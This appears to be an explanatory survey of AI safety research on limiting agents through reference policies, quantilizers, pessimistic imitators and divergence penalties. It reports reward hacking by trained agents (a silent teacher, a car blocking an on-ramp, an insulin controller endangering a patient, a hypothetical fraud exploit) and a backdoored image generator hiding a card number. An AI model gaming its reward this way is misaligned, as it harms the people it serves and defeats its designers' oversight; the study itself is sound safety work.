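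The theorem also shows only that a policy with near-maximal proxy utility fits within the budget. To conclude that this policy is dangerous, we must also assume that an agent can get that close to the maximum only by harmful means, such as taking control of its own reward. That seems plausible for a very capable agent acting in the real world, but less so for one that can only edit a spreadsheet.

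Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, so nobody can run it. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a fault in such reasoning should make us wary of systems that approach it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several recent studies that found a bias toward simplicity in large neural networks. This bias makes Solomonoff induction more relevant to them, but a network that prefers simple explanations may still not assign a sensible probability to every exception it hasn't ruled out.

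The theorem doesn't imply that imitators are dangerous on their own. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behavior, and rejects them all. In the bank example, the imitator's one-in-a-million error becomes a serious problem only when an agent searches for it.

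### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model. They had an agent write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's lines.

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed the agent's network to stay within a fixed budget for the whole 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with budgets of 20 nats and four with budgets of 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

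The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty lines. Further silence used very little, because Mixtral assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so more reward. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for complete silence, but they used nearly all of it to get closer to that.

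GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first.

| Comparison | Better teaching | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents over 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Giving the agent more freedom made the teaching worse. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty lines remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. An agent that can change the course of a conversation by diverging once benefits from a longer conversation, so they advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

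Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. An agent that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents' divergence from real teachers exceeded 10 nats even when their divergence from Mixtral did not.

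This is a reasonable guess, but the paper has no record of real teachers to check it against, so we can't tell how much of the silence came from Mixtral's errors. An agent could also amplify a rare habit that Mixtral had copied accurately.

As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't test one premise of the theorem's argument, that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe. Silence is simple, and it was probably close to optimal for this reward, but it isn't simple *because* it is optimal. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can, with little divergence from the reference policy, steer a language model into a simple pattern that the agent's reward happens to favor.

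A commenter on a forum post about Cohen and colleagues' work compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to make large mistakes. Some image defenses examine a picture at several scales, and the commenter suggested doing the same for text. Most of the silent teacher's tokens look normal one at a time, but a summary such as "the teacher never speaks" looks very odd. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

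### When the reference is overconfident

A learned reference can also make the opposite error and give too little probability to actions in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots whose reference was a neural network trained on demonstrations to predict an average action and a standard deviation for each state. The standard deviation was small near the demonstrations, as it should be, but it shrank almost to zero away from them, where the network had no data. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and doesn't constrain the network's uncertainty anywhere else.

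The KL penalty then becomes very large, for the same reason that a very precise prediction of people's hand positions left a robot almost no room to move. If the agent and the reference are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 but 50 when σ is 0.01. In states that nobody demonstrated, the penalty therefore forces the agent to copy little more than a guess. It also makes training unstable, because the updates to the agent's network grow in proportion to 1/σ².

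Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect with a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. They gave every reference the same average action, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time, and varied only the uncertainty. Agents trained with uncertainty estimates from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, so training made them much worse than the reference. Agents trained with estimates from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The problem remained when the researchers set a minimum for the network's variance or used a *deep ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

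With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process took about 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12. It also solves a learning problem but not a safety problem. A wider reference lets the agent depart further from the average action for the same number of nats, so the agent has the most freedom where nobody has shown it what to do. This helps a simulated hand discover how to open a door, but when mistakes are irreversible, the designers would want the agent to be more careful.

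### Asking for help instead of guessing

A reference that has no basis for a prediction could hand the decision to a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this, the *pessimistic imitator*, which Cohen and colleagues propose as the reference policy. It keeps several plausible models of the people it copies. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and asks a person to choose with the remaining probability.

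The imitator ranks its models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. For example, if the threshold α is 0.05, three models of a careful trader might qualify.

| Model of the trader | Weight | Hold | Cautious trade | Aggressive trade | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
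| B | 30% | 85% | 14% | 1% | – |
| C | 10% | 70% | 25% | 5% | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 86.5% | 12.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

If model A is correct, the trader never makes aggressive trades, but the Bayesian average still gives them a 0.8% probability, and an agent with a ratio cap of ten could make them 8% of the time. The pessimistic imitator gives aggressive trades zero probability, so an agent with finite divergence from it never makes them. An agent that never asked for help would have a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, so an agent with a smaller divergence budget has to ask sometimes.

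The proof of the guarantee takes one line. If the true model τ is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability ν(a) can't exceed τ(a), so ln(π(a)/ν(a)) is at least ln(π(a)/τ(a)) for every action, and averaging gives

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ)

An agent within *b* nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within *b* nats of the real people. The same is true of a ratio cap. If an agent makes no action more than *c* times as likely as it is under ν, it also makes no action more than *c* times as likely as the people do. But the guarantee doesn't make a KL budget any stricter. If the people cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a budget of one nat still allows the agent to cause one up to 9.5% of the time.

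This also resolves the bank example. When the power fails, "a careful clerk" and "a careful clerk who empties the accounts during a power cut" predict different actions. If both are plausible, every action has a low probability under one of them, and the imitator asks for help. If the second is too improbable to qualify, it has no influence on the reference. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

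Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An expert recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, each with its own probability. A client leaves after noticing that the choices no longer match the expert's habits. The imitator started with about half a million models of the expert. For one recommendation, the plausible models gave probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, and the imitator used the lowest. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, or on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

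The guarantees are much weaker than this result suggests. The true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹ if α is 10⁻¹⁴, as in this example, and all the models start out equally likely. But the theorem that limits requests for help bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and here that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768, so the bound is uninformative on this timescale, although the theorem does show that requests eventually become rare.

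### What the repair costs

The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a pessimistic imitator for anything like a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal. The guarantee also requires the true model of the people to be among the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. To choose α, the designers must also estimate how much weight the imitator initially gives to the true model, even though they don't know what that model is.

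People must be available to help, and for long texts they might have to help constantly. If the plausible models leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator finishes a 500-token answer without help only 0.7% of the time. Asking about whole plans instead of single tokens would mean fewer interruptions, but the models have more room to disagree about a whole plan.

The repair also limits what the agent can achieve. One commenter in the forum discussion said the scheme works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another pointed out that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. That commenter also wondered what the imitator would ask in such cases. A person who can't follow a plan can hardly say how they would continue it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this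 and expect their approach to give "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

### Practical relatives

The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action. Cohen and colleagues call such an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. Rudner and colleagues' robot experiments support this caution, since their ensembles were also overconfident away from the training data.

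*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a version that designers can already run. The sampler draws a text from one of *k* models chosen at random. It accepts the text with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all *k*. Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. If one model assigns a text a probability of 0.9 and the other two assign it 0.001, the sampler accepts it only 0.3% of the time. If all three assign it the same probability, the sampler always accepts it. After *R* rejections, the sampler gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models, and designers don't need to know which models those are.

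In a small test, one of three image generators secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random gives an unsafe picture a third of the time. The sampler returned no unsafe pictures for 30 prompts. It returned no picture at all 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, but always returned one when allowed four. The test was deliberately easy, because the unsafe generator gave its own picture a probability of one and every other picture a probability of zero.

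Consensus sampling is a promising defense against backdoors, since an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* models. It helps less with the problem in the theorem, because each language model has already averaged over its own hypotheses. All of the models may give a small probability to emptying the accounts during a power cut, and their agreement would make the action look safe. A pessimistic imitator avoids this by comparing the hypotheses before averaging. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may agree so little about long texts that the sampler almost never answers.

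Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, compare hypotheses directly, but for a simpler kind of policy. In the basic version, each policy always takes the same action in a given state. The learner collects policies that fit all the recorded actions, follows one of them, and uses some of the others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the policy it is following. If the true expert and 99 validators were random draws from the same pool, the expert would be the first of the 100 to disagree at most 1% of the time, so the learner would usually stop before making a mistake. A game-theoretic argument extends this to an expert who isn't a random draw.

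The method works even if the new environment is very different, such as a blizzard for a car that learned in sunshine. But the learner needs recordings of the expert in that environment, so the method can't be used for events that nobody has recorded. The recordings can leave out the expert's actions, as dashcam footage leaves out the driver's steering commands.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, do without such recordings. Their agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is too different from those it has met before. They prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states, so the designers need a measure of similarity that captures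 what matters. Progress is also slow when states have many dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after *T* steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 before constants, little better than a constant loss at every step.

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* agent doesn't try to stay close to a reference. It maximizes expected reward almost all the time, but it initially assigns some probability to rewards as low as −*L*, a large negative number, though actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new risks a large loss for little gain. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this. It also hands over control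 at random moments, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that its maximizing part never causes an event of a sufficiently simple kind before a mentor has caused one. The mentors therefore serve as the reference policy. But the agent still averages over an enormous class of possible environments, much as Solomonoff induction does, so designers would again have to use an approximation.

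## Long tasks and unfamiliar states

Most of the guarantees so far cover a single choice, such as one action or one whole plan. An agent that works for days makes thousands of choices, and a limit on each choice is much weaker than the same limit on the whole task. A long series of small departures can also lead the agent into situations where nobody knows how the reference policy behaves.

### From one step to a whole task

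As Shah warned, ratio caps multiply when an agent quantilizes each action separately. With *q* = 0.5, some 20-step sequences can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference policy. If the agent instead quantilizes the whole plan once, no sequence becomes more than twice as likely.

KL divergences add up instead:

KL(whole run) = Σₜ E_π[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ ρ(·|sₜ) ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step *t*, and the average is over the states that the agent reaches. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. A limit of 0.05 nats per step only lets an agent turn a coin toss into a 66% chance, but over 1,000 steps it allows 50 nats. That is enough for the agent to always carry out a sequence that the reference policy produces once in 5 × 10²¹ runs.

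Such a sequence may be harmless. If careful clerks double-check 95% of their entries, an agent that double-checks all of 1,000 entries is safer than they are but diverges from them by about 51 nats. A strict limit on divergence over the whole task would forbid this. With a total budget of one nat spread evenly over 1,000 coin tosses, the agent can raise the chance of the better result on each toss only from 50% to about 52%. With a ratio cap of ten on the whole run, also spread evenly, a quantilizer can discard only the worst 0.23% of the reference policy's actions at each step. Unless designers know more about how harm arises, they have to choose between a per-step limit that guarantees little and a total limit that allows little improvement.

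### When harms add up

MIRI reports Taylor's warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In a simple game, an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the reference policy picks both at random. If the agent quantilizes the pair with *q* = 1/8, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If it quantilizes each number separately with the same *q*, both numbers are always above 0.875, which happens one time in 64 under the reference policy. If all the harm comes from such pairs, quantilizing separately multiplies the expected harm by 64, while quantilizing the pair multiplies it by at most 8.

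Quantilizing each game separately is much safer if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each game and no game affects the next. The expected harm in each game is then at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's, so the same is true of the total, however many games the agent plays.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Another computer records every purchase as a 1 and every sale as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The trades could encode a dangerous AI. No trade would be more than twice as likely as under the reference policy, but the reference policy would produce the whole file with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The setup is contrived, but real plans also do harm through combinations of ordinary steps, such as buying a chemical, renting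 a laboratory and hiring a courier.

MIRI also mentions Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Such extremes may be common over long periods, because small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. If the reference policy's harms and benefits are both enormous and cancel out, a quantilizer may discard the benefits, as in Carey's analysis of hidden reward.

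### How imitation errors compound

Long tasks also cause trouble for a learned reference policy even when nobody is trying to exploit it. An imitator learns from the states that its demonstrators visited. If it makes a mistake, it may reach a state that none of them visited, where it has nothing to copy. For example, a driver who never drifts towards the edge of the road provides no demonstrations of steering back.

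Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of an *H*-step task. If it always recovers immediately, it loses about εH steps. If it never recovers, the probability that it has gone wrong by step *t* is about εt, and summing over all steps gives a loss of about εH²/2. The table shows the expected number of steps lost when ε is 0.1%.

| Steps in the task | Lost if the imitator recovers at once | Lost if it never recovers |
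|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss is at most about εH² or H, whichever is smaller. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls the H² factor "error compounding" and examines whether it is inevitable or a fault of the usual algorithm. It constructs an environment in which the learner's errors must compound.

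One remedy is to let the imitator act and have the expert supply the right action in whatever states the imitator reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) develops such a method and discusses guarantees that the number of mistakes grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. But the benefit depends on how much harm one wrong action can do even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The harm is small when a car drifts slightly, but it can be as large as the value of the whole task when a program deletes the only backup. The imitator must also be allowed to make mistakes during training, which is unacceptable outside a simulator if those mistakes could be catastrophic.

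Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that recordings alone can be enough. Their imitator minimizes the *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it gives to each recorded action. Developers train language models in the same way. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the imitator's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

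8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

Here *R* is the largest total reward for a run, *N* is the number of policies the imitator could learn, and *n* is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of *R*, whether a run lasts ten steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to one unit of reward per step, *R* grows with *H*, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square.

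The proof works because the imitator and the expert face the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. An imitator that would go wrong in one run in 100 will probably disagree with the expert within the first few hundred recorded runs.

The result has three main conditions. The expert's policy must be among those the imitator can learn, which is unlikely when the expert is a person. The imitator must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because the factor of H² returns if it learns a separate rule for each step. The expert must also be consistent, which people often aren't. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, although more slowly if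 single actions make little difference.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators to copy experts that had learned through reinforcement learning. On a simulated walking robot, the imitator's relative shortfall didn't depend on task length, and on an Atari game it fell slightly as the task got longer. In simplified experiments with language generation, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

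These results make error compounding less of a worry for average performance, but not for rare catastrophes. Designers would have to record about 14 billion runs to bring the bound in the example down from 14% to the 10⁻⁸ that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 needed earlier. The theorem also covers only an imitator acting alone, but an agent with an aspiration leaves the demonstrators' usual states on purpose, because it has to achieve more than they do.

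Penalties on the agent's actions provide little protection once the agent reaches a state that the reference policy never visits. A learned reference policy's predictions of what people would do there are only guesses, and an agent that follows them incurs no penalty. The agent is therefore penalized for reaching the state but not for staying in it, just as it is penalized only once for switching behavior.

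### Limiting visits to states

Designers can instead limit how often the agent visits each state. Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* extends quantilization in this way to *Markov decision processes*, environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The method assumes that harm is a sum of unknown penalties, one for each visit to a state, with later visits counting for less. No penalty is negative, and the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result against any penalties that satisfy these conditions. The worst penalties for the agent are concentrated on the state whose frequency it has increased most, so it maximizes

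E[reward] − η · maxₛ ( Z_π(s) / Z_ρ(s) )

where Z(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state *s*, and η sets how heavily the agent weighs possible harm. The maximum in this formula is a ratio for states instead of actions. If a delivery robot's reference policy spends one step in 10,000 at the top of a staircase and the largest ratio is five, the robot spends at most one step in 2,000 there. It doesn't matter how many ordinary movements could have taken it to the stairs.

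Kosoy proves that the agent doesn't need to remember its history to follow the best such policy if the weight on later visits shrinks by a constant factor. Computing the policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the algorithm requires an exact model of the environment and of how often the reference policy visits each state. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers in general as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

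The assumption about harm also brings back the trading problem. If a state records only the market, a program that buys as often as it sells visits every state as often as the reference policy does, whatever file its trades encode. If the designers included the whole file in the state, the limit would cover every possible file, but there would be about 2^1,000,000 states, far too many for any computer to handle.

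*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also applies quantilization to states. It considers states where the observed reward is wrong, such as standing in a shower that short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor. Suppose at most 10 of 1,000 states are faulty in this way and at least 500 have a true reward of 0.5 or more. A robot that picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.5, and stays there, ends up in a faulty one at most 2% of the time. A robot that maximizes observed reward may go straight to the shower. This simple version assumes the robot can get from any state to any other, which excludes the irreversible mistakes that matter most for safety.

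A different proposal shortens the agent's planning horizon. Over each short interval, the agent looks for a strategy that the user might have followed with some luck, and scores it by how good the user thinks the resulting position is. Such a chess program could play much better than its user without pursuing a long-term goal of its own, but it would depend heavily on the user's judgment. One critic argued that computers are now so much better at chess that people misjudge a large share of the best moves, even those that look good to them.

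### Correlated proxies

Kosoy's limit holds for any non-negative penalties of the assumed kind. Designers who have evidence that their proxy is usually right can get a different guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true goal under familiar behavior. For example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

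The reference policy's *occupancy measure* describes familiar behavior as how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with true reward is *r* > 0 over those states and actions. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the reference policy seldom visits.

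To measure how far the agent moves from the reference policy, they use the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ρ(s, a) ] − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it penalizes very large ratios much less. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²).

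Measure the agent's gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under the reference. The main theorem is then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

To derive the bound, we rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). When the agent changes how often it visits different states, the remainder's average can shift by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this maximum shift from the proxy gain and dividing by *r* gives the bound.

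For example, with *r* = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which is 0.5 here, so no policy at this divergence can reach a proxy gain of 1, for which the bound would be 0.875. At χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 is possible and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5.

A weak correlation makes the guarantee hard to use. At *r* = 0.8, the guarantee is positive only when the agent achieves more than 60% of the largest proxy gain its divergence allows. At *r* = 0.2, it must achieve 98%. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a policy improves both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee. An agent that follows their objective may then do no better than the reference policy.

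### Why penalties on actions can fail

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee. The result covers KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and a broad family of others, however designers scale them. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one, where it stays forever. The proxy reward is mistakenly higher in the bad state.

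Suppose that probability is 1% and the agent doubles it. The divergence is about 0.004 nats per step in the good state. With the paper's weighting of later steps, the bad state's share of the time the agent spends in these two states rises from one half to two thirds. If the probability is 0.1% and later steps count for correspondingly more, doubling it causes the same shift at about a tenth of the divergence per step, so a designer who looks only at the average per step could miss the change. The expected total divergence until the agent leaves the good state is about 0.2 nats in both cases.

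For language models, the penalties on actions and on occupancy are often the same. They are identical when a model gives one answer to each prompt. For KL divergence, they remain equal even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment also affects what happens next.

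### Tests in four environments

They tested the penalties in four realistic environments, each with its own reference policy.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitator of a standard model of human driving | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes |
| Pandemic | Imitator of hand-written and real government strategies | Omits some political costs | Includes those costs |
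| Blood glucose | Imitator of a conventional insulin controller | Mainly the cost of insulin | Low health risk for the patient |
| Chatbot | Language model tuned on example answers | Small reward model | Much larger reward model |

In all four, the proxy correlated with true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing it without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, for example, a car stopped on the on-ramp forever and blocked the cars behind it, so highway traffic could keep moving fast.

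An occupancy penalty is harder to apply than an action penalty because nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly. The researchers trained a second network to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. If the network rates a state and action as 20 times more likely to have come from the agent than from the reference policy, the ratio of their occupancy measures there is about 20, and the agent's reward falls accordingly. This requires new runs of the reference policy throughout training, which is easy in a simulator but expensive if the reference is a group of people.

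The next table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The occupancy penalties here cover both states and actions.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
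| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as action penalty |
| Occupancy penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as action penalty |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The two penalties differed most clearly in glucose control. Under an action penalty, the agent gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money, and the patient's glucose gradually moved far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty prevented this, and the agent closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the agent trained with the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of that gap. In traffic, action penalties already worked well, and state-only versions of the occupancy penalty did no better.

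For the chatbot, the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence affected reliability more than the typical result. Another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference policy's. The median chatbot trained with chi-squared divergence won 52.8% of comparisons, against 51.5% with KL divergence. But the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9%, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

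The researchers picked the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which designers couldn't have done. The results were sensitive to this choice. In the pandemic simulator, halving the best strength for the chi-squared occupancy penalty lowered the score from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the reference policy's. That best strength was only 0.02 standard deviations of the proxy reward. Under the theorem, the strength should be √(1 − r²) standard deviations, so a penalty that weak would be justified only if *r* were at least 0.9998. At 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, the agent did about as well as the reference policy. The experiments therefore support occupancy penalties as a practical method more than they support the guarantee.

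### Disasters that the correlation misses

Designers can estimate *r* by comparing the proxy with their own judgments on a sample of the reference policy's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues show that *r* is at least 1 − ε if a learned proxy's average squared error in such a sample is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true reward. But a sample of ordinary behavior is unlikely to include a rare disaster, so the estimate may be far too high.

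Suppose the reference policy enters a disastrous state on one step in a million. The state causes a loss of 10,000 standard deviations of ordinary true reward, but the proxy mistakenly scores it 200 standard deviations above average. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of missing this state, so the designers estimate *r* from ordinary behavior and get 0.8. They then train an agent to maximize proxy reward at χ² = 0.25, which should guarantee a true gain of about 0.25.

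The agent enters the disastrous state on about one step in 10,000, which is about 100 times as often as the reference policy. Its ordinary behavior improves by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the disasters lower the average result by about 1, for a net loss of about 0.6. The theorem still holds, because the correlation between the proxy and the designers' goal is about −0.12 when the disaster is included. The designers were wrong to think it was positive.

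Measures that keep training stable can also hide the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, limited the penalty for any single step and ignored the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end when they estimated χ². Both measures are reasonable when the aim is good average performance, but a state that the agent visits on one step in 10,000 could fall entirely within the ignored 1%, however large its ratio.

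A ratio cap on visits to states, as in quantilal control, would still work in this example. With a cap of ten, the agent enters the disastrous state at most once in 100,000 steps. The expected loss from disasters falls to about 0.1 standard deviations, and the agent keeps nearly all of its ordinary improvement.

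## Comparing the candidates on one task

This section compares all four candidates on an invented task in which an agent restocks a company's laboratory each week. The agent can do nothing, repeat the usual order, order from a cheaper new supplier, or exploit an accounting fault that marks unpaid invoices as paid. The proxy utility, measured as supplies received per euro spent, is 0, 0.6, 1 and 5 for these actions, respectively. Although the exploit scores highest, it is a catastrophe, because it is fraud on a scale that would ruin the company. The designers set an aspiration of 0.8.

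| Reference | Do nothing | Usual order | New supplier | Exploit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.65 |
| Human | 10% | 70% | 19.999% | 0.001% | 0.62 |
| Pretrained | 10% | 65% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 0.64 |

The do-nothing reference gives every other action a little probability, since otherwise the agent could never order anything. The human and pretrained references behave almost alike, except that the pretrained model commits the fraud 100 times as often.

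The next table shows how often two agents built on each reference use the exploit. One is the exponential tilt with an expected utility of exactly 0.8. The other is the quantilizer with the largest *q* that reaches 0.8.

| Reference | Exploit under the reference | Tilt | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Uniform | 25% | 7.1% | 25% |
| Human | 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.0025% |
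| Pretrained | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.19% |

The uniform reference is a special case because its expected utility is already above 0.8, mostly because of the exploit. A quantilizer cannot lower expected utility, so the closest it can get to the target is to set *q* = 1 and copy the reference. The tilt can lower it with a negative multiplier, here about −0.33, which makes high-scoring actions less likely. If the designers had asked for *at least* 0.8, the tilt would also have copied the reference and used the exploit a quarter of the time. SatisfIA prefers target ranges to satisficing for a related reason, since a satisficer still has an objective function where higher is better. An upper limit helps here, but the tilt still uses the exploit 7.1% of the time, which is far too often.

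These probabilities are for a single week. Over a year of independent weekly decisions, the tilt of the human reference has about a 61% chance of committing the fraud at least once. The quantilizer's chance is about 0.13% with the human reference and 9.5% with the pretrained reference.

### What a cleaner reference buys

Replacing the pretrained reference with the human one cuts the exploit's probability by a factor of 77 for the quantilizer, but only from 2.5% to 1.8% for the tilt. The tilt's multiplier rises to make up the missing utility, as it does when designers filter a reference. Here it rises from 0.75 to 1.74, which cancels nearly all the benefit.

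Reducing the human reference's fraud rate by another factor of 100, to one in ten million decisions, lowers the tilt's probability of fraud only to 0.78%. Designers should therefore add a ratio cap before spending years on a better reference.

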